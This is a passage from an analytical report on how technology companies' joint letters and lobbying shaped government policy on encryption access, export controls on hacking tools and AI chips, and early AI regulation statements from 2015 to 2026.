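The paper also gives a reason to doubt that industry's support was decisive. It already described the prospects of legislation as "dim" and stated that few companies took the threat seriously. Robert Litt, the intelligence agencies' top lawyer, wrote to colleagues in August that Congress was very hostile but that this could change after an attack in which encryption had hindered the police. Another official told the Post that the government had no clear example of a death that access would have prevented.

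A second leaked paper examined ways to open encrypted devices, such as splitting a key between several holders or forcing a phone to upload an unencrypted backup. The paper called four methods technically feasible but advised against proposing any of them, citing "industry and civil society's combative reaction to government statements to date", as quoted in HotHardware's *Obama Administration Sought Ways To Circumvent Smartphone Encryption, But Feared Certain Backlash*. The drafters probably had the May letter in mind, since it was a joint reply by industry and civil society to officials' statements, but they did not name it.

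The Cabinet decided on 1 October 2015 not to seek a law requiring companies to decrypt data for law enforcement, according to AppleInsider's *Obama administration opts to avoid mandatory decryption for law enforcement requests*. FBI director James Comey told the Senate of the decision a week later. The Guardian's *White House not seeking law allowing access to encrypted messages* (2015) reported that the White House was not seeking legislation "at this time". The Daily Dot pointed out that campaigners wanted Obama to publicly reject backdoors (deliberate weaknesses that let the government in), and he had not done so. The FBI could still press companies in private.

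The signatories got part of what they wanted. It is plausible that their letter influenced the decision, and the evidence for this is unusually good. The papers show that officials took the companies' opposition into account, but no official attributed the decision to the letter.

### Apple, the FBI and the Burr-Feinstein draft

In December 2015 a couple who supported Islamic State killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the kind of event Litt had described. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode of one attacker's iPhone. The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their decisions. Apple refused, arguing that the government would ask for the same tool again.

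Dozens of companies supported Apple in briefs to the court. Amazon, which had not signed the 2015 letter, filed one with Facebook, Google, Microsoft and others, and Twitter, eBay and Reddit were among the companies that filed another. In these briefs, which had a narrower purpose than a letter, the companies asked the judge to find that Congress had never given courts such a power. Police organisations and relatives of some of the victims filed briefs for the FBI.

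On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the Justice Department said that an outside party had offered a way into the phone, and a week later it dropped the case. Its inspector general later found that the FBI had not asked all of its own specialists and contractors for help before going to court. Dropping the case ended the order the companies had opposed but left the legal question open. There is no evidence that the companies' briefs influenced the result.

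Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, who led the Senate Intelligence Committee, published a draft bill that April. It would have required companies under court order to hand over data in readable form or help the government make it readable. Reform Government Surveillance, CCIA and two other industry groups wrote to the senators that the bill would force companies to put government access ahead of security when designing their products. The senators never introduced the bill. The companies plausibly influenced that outcome, but the evidence is weak, because Senator Ron Wyden had promised to filibuster the bill, the White House had declined to back it, and most bills fail anyway.

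### Australia's law of 2018

The Australian government published a draft of its Assistance and Access bill in August 2018. The bill let agencies ask companies for voluntary help, order them to use a capability they already had, or order them to build a new one. The government said it did not want backdoors. The bill barred orders to create a "systemic weakness", but critics complained that it did not define the term.

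The Digital Industry Group, whose members included Facebook, Google and Twitter, joined telecommunications bodies and civil-society groups in an alliance against the bill. They asked Parliament to slow down and narrow the bill's powers. Apple and many security specialists also objected.

Parliament passed the bill on 6 December 2018, its last sitting day of the year. The opposition Labor Party dropped its proposed further amendments at the last moment because it did not want to be blamed for leaving the police without the powers over Christmas. Earlier negotiations between the two main parties had added a definition of "systemic weakness" and a requirement that a second minister approve any order to build a new capability. The companies had raised both subjects, so they plausibly influenced these changes. They lost on the main question, since the government gained the power to order new capabilities.

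### The "ghost" proposal and the Online Safety Act

Britain already had a similar power under its Investigatory Powers Act of 2016. The government can serve a company with a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to help investigators.

In November 2018 two officials from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, suggested a way for investigators to read encrypted messages. Because the company that runs a messaging service usually controls who is in a conversation, it could add an investigator to a chat and suppress the notice that someone had joined. Each user's phone would then encrypt messages to the investigator as it does to everyone else. The officials argued that this would leave the encryption intact and resemble a traditional wiretap.

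In May 2019, 47 signatories asked GCHQ to abandon what critics called the ghost proposal. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, as well as civil-society groups and security experts. They agreed that the proposal would leave the mathematics of the encryption intact, but said users could no longer trust a service to tell them who was listening. Ian Levy, one of the two GCHQ officials behind it, replied that the proposal was hypothetical and meant to start a discussion.

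The government did not publicly adopt the plan, but it kept the legal power that might allow it. Notices are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company was ordered to carry out the plan. The signatories appear to have partly won, and they plausibly influenced the outcome.

Ministers then turned from targeted access to searching for child abuse images. The Online Safety Bill let Ofcom, the communications regulator, require a service to use approved technology to find such images, including in private messages. On an end-to-end encrypted service, this would probably require client-side scanning, in which software checks content on the user's device before it is encrypted.

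In April 2023 the heads of WhatsApp, Signal, Element, Session, Threema, Viber and Wire published a letter asking the British government to rethink the bill. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, had already said Signal would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption, and WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, had said WhatsApp would sooner accept a ban. Dozens of British security researchers published a separate letter in July.

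On 6 September, as the bill neared its final stage, the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could order scanning only where it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Press reports presented this as a retreat, because no such technology existed for encrypted messages. Other ministers said nothing had changed. The power stayed in the Act, so Ofcom could still order scanning if it later decided that a method was good enough.

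The messaging companies got part of what they wanted, and they plausibly influenced the outcome. The statement addressed their main complaint five months after their letter, but ministers did not credit them, and Apple and the researchers had also objected by then. WhatsApp and Signal could continue to operate in Britain without changing their products.

### Apple's dispute with the British government

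In February 2025 the press reported that the British government had served Apple with a technical capability notice. It targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud feature that keeps the encryption keys on a user's devices, so that Apple cannot read the data even with a warrant. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain that month. Martin (2026) observed in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appeared to have complied with the notice by withdrawing the feature.

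Members of the Global Encryption Coalition, which includes companies, civil-society groups and experts, sent a letter asking the government to rescind the notice. American politicians had more influence. President Trump compared the demand to something you hear about in China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then his director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review.

Britain reportedly withdrew the first notice and issued a second, believed to cover only British users. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new demand as a retreat. By August 2026 Apple had challenged the new demand before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears some national security cases. The British rights groups Liberty (2026) and Privacy International were pursuing a parallel complaint.

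The government argued throughout that even confirming that a notice existed would harm national security. In a judgment published on 19 November 2026, the tribunal rejected that argument and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. It has not yet considered whether the notice was lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. British customers still cannot turn the feature on. Apple has told existing British users that they will have to turn it off, but had set no deadline as of 21 November, according to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

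The signatories wanted the government to rescind the notice for everyone. So far they have got part of what they wanted, since the demand no longer seems to cover foreign users. There is no evidence that the coalition's letter caused this change, and the government gave way only on the point that American officials cared about most.

### The European Union's scanning proposal

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order services to search private messages for child abuse material and for adults grooming children. The orders could have covered end-to-end encrypted services. Opponents called the plan "chat control".

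The European Parliament took a narrower position in November 2023, which required judges to approve orders aimed at particular suspects and excluded encrypted messages. The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, could not agree. The Czech, Spanish, Belgian, Hungarian and Polish presidencies of the Council all failed to find a compromise, according to Euronews (2025). A large enough minority can block a law in the Council, and Germany's population makes it hard to build a majority without German support.

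Signal said it would leave the EU rather than scan users' messages. In October 2025 several dozen European technology firms, including the encrypted email providers Proton and Tuta, wrote an open letter to the member states arguing that the proposed law would destroy the privacy that distinguished them from their American competitors. Hundreds of scientists had also signed letters against earlier versions.

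That month the German government refused to support mandatory scanning. Denmark, which held the Council presidency, then abandoned it, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. The Council agreed its position in November. Under that position, providers could choose to scan unencrypted messages, but nobody could order them to scan everyone's.

Big technology companies broadly welcomed the new text, though CCIA's European arm was more cautious. Reuter (2026) notes in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo already scan voluntarily. They need an exemption from EU privacy law to do so. The Danish text offered them a permanent exemption and spared them a costly obligation. The privacy groups, which had agreed with the companies only about the orders, opposed voluntary mass scanning as well.

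The Internet Society's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position* described the Council as "informed by expert input", and EFF credited digital-rights groups. Both organisations are campaigners describing their own side's success. German objections are the best-documented cause of the Council's position, although the letters may have contributed to those objections.

The exemption for voluntary scanning expired on 3 April 2026, after the Council and Parliament failed to agree on extending it. In July they adopted a new one that lasts until 3 April 2028. It excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, at Parliament's insistence, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. In a statement recorded by the Council of the EU (2026), France objected that the exclusion was too broad. Another Council record shows that Italy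 wanted the permanent law to exclude encrypted content too.

Negotiators provisionally accepted that exclusion of encrypted messages for the permanent law, but the protection looked less secure by December. At least nine member states wanted providers to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. The anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that Parliament still wanted searches to target specific users and require advance approval. Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) reports that in November the Council was apparently considering how to bypass Parliament's negotiators. The German Bar Association then warned that Ireland, which now holds the Council presidency, had proposed deleting the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. The association feared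 that this would permit client-side scanning.

*EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists published another letter against indiscriminate scanning on 1 December. Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law. The next negotiating session is due on 8 December. For now the companies have partly won, and plausibly influenced the outcome, because neither the member states nor Parliament still supports orders to scan everyone's messages.

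### The case for access

Governments have a serious case for police access to encrypted messages. After the Apple ruling, a British spokesperson said that a judge can authorise the police to enter a suspect's home, open a parcel or search a car, and that the same should apply online. The spokesperson added that such decisions should be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". A company that encrypts messages by default in effect decides, without a public vote, that no warrant will ever work against it.

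Child-protection groups emphasise the need to find crimes that nobody has reported. Providers convert images into digital fingerprints and compare them with a list of known abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation (2025), a British charity that finds and removes such images, supports this matching as effective and compatible with privacy. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of suspected abuse in the United States, received about 36 million in 2023, most of them from Meta's services. Once a service uses end-to-end encryption, its operator can no longer check images in transit. When the EU exemption lapsed in April 2026, even providers of unencrypted services lost their specific legal basis for scanning messages. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that in early December the foundation told the Irish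 government that children's safety was at risk unless it finished the law "without delay".

The companies' strongest reply is that lawful access creates a target for hackers. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into US telephone networks, reportedly reaching the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. In response, FBI and cybersecurity officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging. The breach is good evidence for the companies' argument, though it doesn't show how large the risk would be in a different design.

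The signatories of the 2015 letter overstated the consensus when they wrote that every expert who had spoken publicly agreed with them. Three years later, the two GCHQ officials, both specialists, argued that access could be workable for some services. The companies also tend to answer the case for police access with arguments against mass scanning. A warrant against one suspect intrudes on far fewer people than a search of everyone's photographs, so objections to mass scanning do not refute the case for access under a warrant.

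### Why some campaigns did better

The table covers the attempts by governments to gain or use a power of access in which lawmakers or ministers had a clear choice.

| Case | Threat to withdraw a service | Divisions among officials or governments | Legislature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | None | Trade and technology agencies against police and intelligence agencies | Hostile to a mandate | Partly won |
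| Burr-Feinstein draft, 2016 | None | White House declined to support it | No majority in sight | Won |
| Australia, 2018 | None from the large platforms | Few in public | Both main parties voted for the law | Lost |
| UK Online Safety Bill, 2023 | Signal, with WhatsApp ready to accept a ban | Few in public | Government majority, with the main opposition party also in favour | Partly won |
| UK notice to Apple, 2025 to 2026 | Apple withdrew one feature | British government against American officials | No vote needed | Partly won |
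| EU proposal, 2022 to 2026 | Signal | Member states against each other | Parliament opposed scanning everyone | Partly won, still open |

Security specialists opposed the government in all of these cases, including Australia, so expert support does not explain the differences. It mattered more where officials already disagreed. Deeks's *The International Legal Dynamics of Encryption* describes how US agencies with different responsibilities struggled to weigh the benefits of encryption against its drawbacks. In 2015 the trade and diplomatic agencies could use the experts' and companies' arguments against the FBI. In Australia no similar group within the government publicly fought for the companies, and once Labor gave way, the companies had no votes left to win.

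A threat to leave seems to have helped most in Britain in 2023, where the government otherwise had the votes it needed. Signal's threat was credible because it is a non-profit with little to lose in one country. Millions of British voters use WhatsApp and would have blamed ministers for losing it. By contrast, when Apple withdrew its iCloud feature, new British users' backups went back to a form that Apple can decrypt for the police, so the government got much of the access it wanted and most customers noticed no change.

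## Export controls on hacking tools and AI chips, 2013 to 2026

In the 1990s, computer makers wanted the US government to raise the speed above which a computer needed an export licence. Governments later tried to control the tools and knowledge used to break into computers, which are harder to measure than speed. Security companies and researchers objected, and US officials wrote that the objections had changed their policy. Makers of AI chips protested in similar ways against the controls that began in 2022, but they achieved much less until a new president took office.

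### The agreement on intrusion software

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, the archives of fallen governments revealed that European and North American companies had sold them surveillance technology. Critics blamed Britain and France in particular for allowing such exports. According to testimony in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Internet Freedom and Export Controls* (2016), both countries later proposed new controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which then had 41 members. In December 2013 the members agreed to control equipment for monitoring internet traffic and tools connected with "intrusion software". Kevin J. Wolf, the US Commerce Department's head of export administration, later told Congress that the members had in mind the products of companies such as Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma in Germany and Vupen in France (*Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*, 2016).

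The members defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a computer's defences, and then either extracts data or changes the normal running of a program so that it follows outside instructions. They controlled the platforms that generate, deliver or direct such software, and the "technology" (in export law, non-public technical information) for developing it. They decided not to control the software itself because anyone with an infected phone could unwittingly export it by forwarding an email.

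Security researchers produce that kind of information every day. To show a software maker that a flaw is serious, a researcher usually writes an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to take over a test machine. The exploit gets past a defence and makes the machine run outside instructions, so it fits the definition. A detailed explanation of how to build it could count as controlled technology. A researcher in Boston might have needed a licence to email that explanation privately to a software maker in Berlin. She could have posted it on a public website without one, even though criminals could read it there, because the export rules do not cover published information.

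Companies also hire penetration testers to attack their networks and find weak points. The testers' tools have to behave like a criminal's for the test to be useful. Even some defensive products came close to the definition. According to Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, security vendors complained that their software has to hook into other programs and alter how they run.

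### The US proposal of May 2015

The United States usually adopts Wassenaar changes within about six months, as a final rule. For the 2013 changes, the Commerce Department took until 20 May 2015 and published only a proposal, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), in the Federal Register. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. Officials would normally have refused a licence for products able to use "zero-day" exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. They could also have demanded the relevant source code. The department said the controls covered commercial penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities.

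US export law also treats giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. In July 2015, four members of Congress pointed out that researchers often report flaws to a company's general email address and cannot know who will read them, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*.

Part of the problem was how the United States drafted its rule. EFF compared the proposal with Britain's version, which did not try to control exploits or vulnerability reports. Privacy International, however, maintained in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the controls did not restrict research into exploits, or even their sale. Vann Van Diepen, a State Department official, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that most other Wassenaar members had applied the control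 for over a year "without apparent controversy", but he conceded that the American proposal had "missed the mark".

### The comments and the coalition

Commerce received more than 260 comments in 60 days, and Wolf described virtually all of them as negative. Google's was among the most specific. Martin and Willis (2015), who worked on export compliance and browser security at the company, wrote that it might have to request thousands or even tens of thousands of licences to cover emails, bug-tracking systems and some in-person conversations. The department had said that information about a flaw and its causes would stay uncontrolled, but Google's lawyers thought the text sometimes did control it. The company wanted a standing exception for anyone reporting a bug to the manufacturer, and wanted Wassenaar's members to rewrite the definition.

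Several companies organised the Coalition for Responsible Cybersecurity to fight the proposal. According to Help Net Security's *Coalition for Responsible Cybersecurity fights proposed export control regulations*, its members included Symantec, FireEye, Ionic Security, Synack and WhiteHat. A later statement published by BSA, a software trade association, also lists Intel, Microsoft, Raytheon and Philips. In a joint letter described in the National Foreign Trade Council's *Organizations Express Concern Proposed Cyber Export Regulations Could Harm*, ten business organisations supported the aim of the controls but warned against adopting the proposal without substantial changes.

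Human rights groups were in a difficult position because they had campaigned for controls on surveillance exports. In joint comments with other groups, EFF (2015) recommended ways to narrow the rule while still restricting sales to repressive governments. The case for such restrictions grew stronger during the comment period, when an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's files on 5 July. The files revealed dealings with security agencies in more than 20 countries, including Sudan. But a Symantec executive later told Congress that Italy's export authorities had given Hacking Team a general licence to sell worldwide, so the companies could argue that the Wassenaar text burdened researchers without stopping its main target.

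In December 2015 Jim Langevin, a Democrat, and Michael McCaul, a Republican, led a letter from House members to Susan Rice, the national security adviser. The Washington Times (2015) counted 126 signatories, more than a quarter of the House. In January 2016 Symantec, VMware, Microsoft and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, testified at the House hearing, where Wolf said his department would not adopt the rule as proposed.

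ITI and 11 other associations then wrote to three Cabinet secretaries, asking them to renegotiate the 2013 text. The other signatories included the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the American Petroleum Institute, whose members buy security products and run networks that need defending. Their signatures served the same purpose as those of the manufacturers and retailers who had joined the encryption letters of the 1990s. On 1 March Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker replied that the United States had proposed to eliminate the control on technology for developing intrusion software. The trade newsletter WTTL (2016) described her letter as a response to ITI's, and the lawyer Hall (2016) noted in *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* that she sent it to several companies and associations that had commented.

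### The renegotiated text of 2017

Changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement need the agreement of every member, and most members other than the United States had already written the 2013 controls into their own law. In December 2016 the members accepted only minor changes. The new Trump administration sought changes again, and in December 2017 the members agreed to three changes.

The controls on software and hardware would now apply to tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, which was narrower than the previous wording, tools that operate or communicate with it. Products limited to basic software updates became exempt. Most importantly for researchers, the members also exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting flaws) or "cyber incident response" (handling attacks), which was close to what Google had requested in 2015.

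Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, and Iain Mulholland, who had testified for VMware at the 2016 hearing, joined the technical talks from June 2016 and helped with the wording. Moussouris wrote in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, published in The Hill, that without the change, export paperwork could have delayed the response to an attack such as the WannaCry worm by days or weeks. The broad definition of intrusion software stayed, however, so Hinck thought that some legitimate tools unrelated to reporting vulnerabilities or responding to attacks could still need licences.

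The Commerce Department adopted the revised controls in October 2021 and added a licence exception for most destinations. Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022) records that the controls took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

### Is this the best-documented success?

The department wrote in the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) that the comments had revealed serious problems and that it had decided to renegotiate "based on these comments." Research on federal rulemaking found that many agencies cite comments to protect a rule in court without changing its text. In this case the text changed, and each of the three changes addressed a complaint in the comments.

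The department was already partly persuaded, though. Wolf testified that his staff had grown worried while drafting the rule that the technology control might harm the government's cyber defence, and that they published a proposal to gather evidence. Federal agencies that defend networks shared the concern. Congress added pressure, and Langevin (2016), in *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*, credited industry, several agencies and 124 House colleagues. Nobody isolated the effect of the ITI letter from that of the earlier comments, many of which came from individual researchers.

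The companies won, and there is documented evidence that their joint campaign influenced the result. Without the 2015 objections, the United States would probably have adopted some version of the Wassenaar controls on hacking tools, as most other members had done. Auditors traced the 2002 increase in the computer export threshold more precisely, to a single letter, but that increase would probably have happened anyway. The Wassenaar campaign is therefore the best-documented success so far.

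Symantec, FireEye and other security vendors gained most directly, because they could keep selling abroad and sharing information between offices. Google and Microsoft kept their bug bounty programmes, and independent researchers avoided rules they had no lawyers to interpret. American sellers of internet-monitoring equipment also gained. The proposed controls on their products drew far fewer comments, but the department held them back with the rest until 2022, so these companies had almost seven more years without the licence requirement.

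### The first controls on AI chips

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture its own, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members account for 99% of the US industry by revenue, accepted the goal of national security in its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022). It urged officials to apply the rules in a targeted way and together with other countries, but did not ask the government to withdraw them.

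The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Connection speed matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that work together. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lowered the connection speed of its best products and legally sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

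By the summer of 2023 officials were preparing to close this gap. Fortune's *Semiconductor CEOs head to Washington to fight China chip sales restrictions* (2023) called the industry's response a "last-ditch effort". The chief executives of Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm met officials on 17 July. The same day, SIA publicly asked the administration to "refrain from further restrictions" until it had consulted industry and experts more extensively on whether the controls were narrow, clear, consistent and coordinated with allies. It argued that continued sales to China supported the investment that Congress had just subsidised through the CHIPS and Science Act, and that repeated restrictions invited Chinese retaliation. The officials listened to the executives but made no commitments, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Chip CEOs Urge US to Study Impact of China Curbs* (2023).

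Three months later the government tightened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explains that the agency dropped the connection-speed limit, partly because of public comments. This made the rule stricter for chip makers, because a slow connection no longer exempted a powerful chip. The agency also limited performance density, which is processing performance divided by the area of the chip, to stop buyers from getting around the rule by combining many small chips. Subsidiaries of Chinese companies now needed licences wherever they were. But the agency exempted chips for consumer products and created a faster procedure, with an answer in 25 days, for some chips just below the limit.

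The Semiconductor Industry Association warned again in its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2023) that broad, unilateral controls could harm the industry without improving security. It had failed to prevent the new controls, and there is no evidence that its July statement influenced the outcome. The consumer exemption narrowed the rule, but officials did not attribute it to the association.

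McCaul's position helps to explain why the same kind of appeal worked in 2016 and failed in 2023. He had led the House letter against the intrusion software rule, which he and the companies believed would weaken American security. By July 2023 he chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the day after the chief executives' meetings he urged the White House to tighten the chip controls and put national security "ahead of commercial interests" (*McCaul Statement Ahead of Chip CEOs Efforts to Stop U.S. Export Controls*, 2023). The security companies had made a security argument that the government's own specialists shared, whereas the chip makers argued about revenue and the security agencies opposed them.

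### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, during its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended the controls from China to most of the world. The rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips freely. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China, remained almost entirely cut off. The rule capped exports to every other country, in most cases at about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed AI models.

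Large cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad if they kept at least three quarters of their computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. The government wanted to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in friendly countries.

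In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration issued its rule limiting AI chip exports, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, urged the Commerce Department in a letter not to rush it out. ITI argued that the limits would let competitors take over foreign markets. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) complained that officials had prepared such a large change without consulting the industry, and Nvidia and Oracle criticized the rule in their own statements. The administration published it on 13 January but gave companies until 15 May to comply, which left President Trump to decide whether to enforce it.

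Companies then disagreed about what to do with the rule. Microsoft wanted the new administration to remove the national limits but keep the security requirements for data centres. Anthropic, which buys chips rather than selling them, supported the rule and wanted some of the limits tightened. In April seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Department to withdraw it.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Its main reasons were that the rule would have burdened American companies and that it insulted dozens of friendly countries by placing them in a second tier. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, and Nvidia announced a large sale of chips to a Saudi state-backed AI company during the visit.

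The trade associations failed to stop the rule in January, but the department abandoned it in May. Their letters plausibly contributed, since the first reason the department gave was also theirs. Trump also had his own reasons to abandon the rule, which came from his predecessor and stood in the way of deals he wanted with Gulf governments. Nvidia and its competitor AMD gained access to more customers. Oracle, which was expanding quickly in Malaysia, gained more than Microsoft or Google. The largest cloud companies could probably have met the conditions for a general authorisation, and the rule might have protected them from smaller competitors that could not.

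### Nvidia's access to the president

Nvidia had meanwhile designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit the 2023 limits. The rule measures processing performance by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs by the length of the numbers it handles. The H20 scores 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which sellers of similar chips had to notify the government. But its fast connections and memory make it useful for running trained AI models.

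In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which in effect stopped sales, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been talking to Trump directly. They met in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Twenty national security specialists and former officials asked the Commerce Department in an open letter to reverse this decision, but it did not.

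Trump told reporters in August that he had wanted the government to receive 20% of the revenue from these sales, and that Huang had negotiated him down to 15%. AMD accepted the same terms for its own China chip. Nvidia's influence is therefore on the public record, but it came from Huang's direct lobbying, and no joint letter played a documented part. The gain to Nvidia was smaller than it first appeared, because Chinese officials soon discouraged domestic companies from buying the H20.

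### The GAIN AI Act

The next dispute was between chip makers and some of their largest customers. The GAIN AI Act, which Republican Senator Jim Banks sponsored with support from Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would have required chip makers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China or other countries under arms embargoes. Sellers would have had to certify that they had no backlog of American orders. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025.

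The bill promised cloud companies a better place in the queue for scarce chips, and included an exemption meant to help trusted American companies ship chips to their own data centres abroad. Microsoft supported the bill publicly, and officials of Amazon's cloud business told Senate staff privately that they did too, according to The Wall Street Journal that November. Anthropic also backed it. In Stigler's terms, chips are a complement to cloud services, so the cloud companies wanted a rule that would increase their own supply. Nvidia wanted as many competing buyers as possible. It argued that the bill would solve a problem that did not exist, because no American customer was waiting as a result of sales to China.

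ITI had represented both sides in opposing the diffusion rule, but it could not easily do so in this argument, so companies mostly lobbied individually. The White House opposed the measure, and Huang visited Trump and Republican senators on 3 December. The final text of the defence bill, published on 7 December, left the measure out. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance, by the metric in the export rules.

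The bill the cloud companies supported failed, but some of its aims survived in the Commerce Department's January 2026 terms for H200 licences. The department required sellers to certify that exports would not delay American orders, and it capped sales to China at half the volume sold to US customers. The bill's supporters plausibly influenced these conditions. Nvidia, which opposed the bill, plausibly contributed to its defeat, although the White House had made its own opposition known before Huang's visit and many members of Congress were reluctant to defy the president.

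### Remote access and the defence bill of 2026

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing time from a data centre in another country. For years, the export rules did not clearly cover this. Officials knew of the gap by October 2023, when they requested comments on the risks of cloud services. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill by a large majority to give the Commerce Department clearer authority over remote access.

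Since 19 November 2026, the department has required exporters to get licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The department issued an interim final rule, which an agency can apply first and revise after comments, so it is too early to judge whether companies will win changes. Overseas data centres with Chinese customers stand to lose business, and Nvidia may lose some of their orders. American AI developers stand to gain, because their Chinese competitors will have less computing power.

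Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times. The report is evidence that export controls can slow Chinese AI, an effect the chip makers have tended to play down.

In 2023 the Commerce Department justified restricting China's access to computing power on security grounds, saying that AI can speed up military planning and logistics, improve radar and electronic warfare, and support the surveillance of minorities and dissidents through facial recognition. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained restricted chips despite being on a US blacklist. It estimated that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips had already reached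 China.

The smuggling figures also support the industry's argument that chips get past the controls. Chip makers add that lost sales reduce their research budgets, and that every restriction gives Chinese customers another reason to buy from domestic makers such as Huawei. These warnings are reasonable for the long run but have little bearing on the next few years, when Chinese factories would have to replace the most advanced foreign chips while the United States and its allies restrict the machines needed to make them.

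On 3 December 2026 Congress was again considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill. The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval before going ahead.

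## AI statements and bills, 2023 and 2024

Computer and chip makers had argued with governments over export rules for decades, but AI developers had no such history at the start of 2023 because hardly any law dealt specifically with their models. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Over the next seven months, researchers, executives and officials published four texts about what AI laboratories and governments should do.

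Of the four statements, only the White House commitments of July 2023 came from companies. Individuals signed the other three, so these are coalition letters in a loose sense, but the signers included the heads or senior staff of rival AI companies.

### The pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk

The first text came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated eight days after GPT-4 appeared, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose one if the companies could not arrange it quickly. The institute's newsletter named the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari as supporters.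 The list of signatories eventually reached 31,810 names.

No laboratory paused, and no government ordered a pause. A laboratory that stopped alone would have fallen behind the others, and an agreement to stop together might have broken antitrust law. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI.

The signatories also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated content, audits, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 included some of these measures. It required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as very large computing clusters, to the government, and it directed the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content. It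 did not create a regulator or any new liability.

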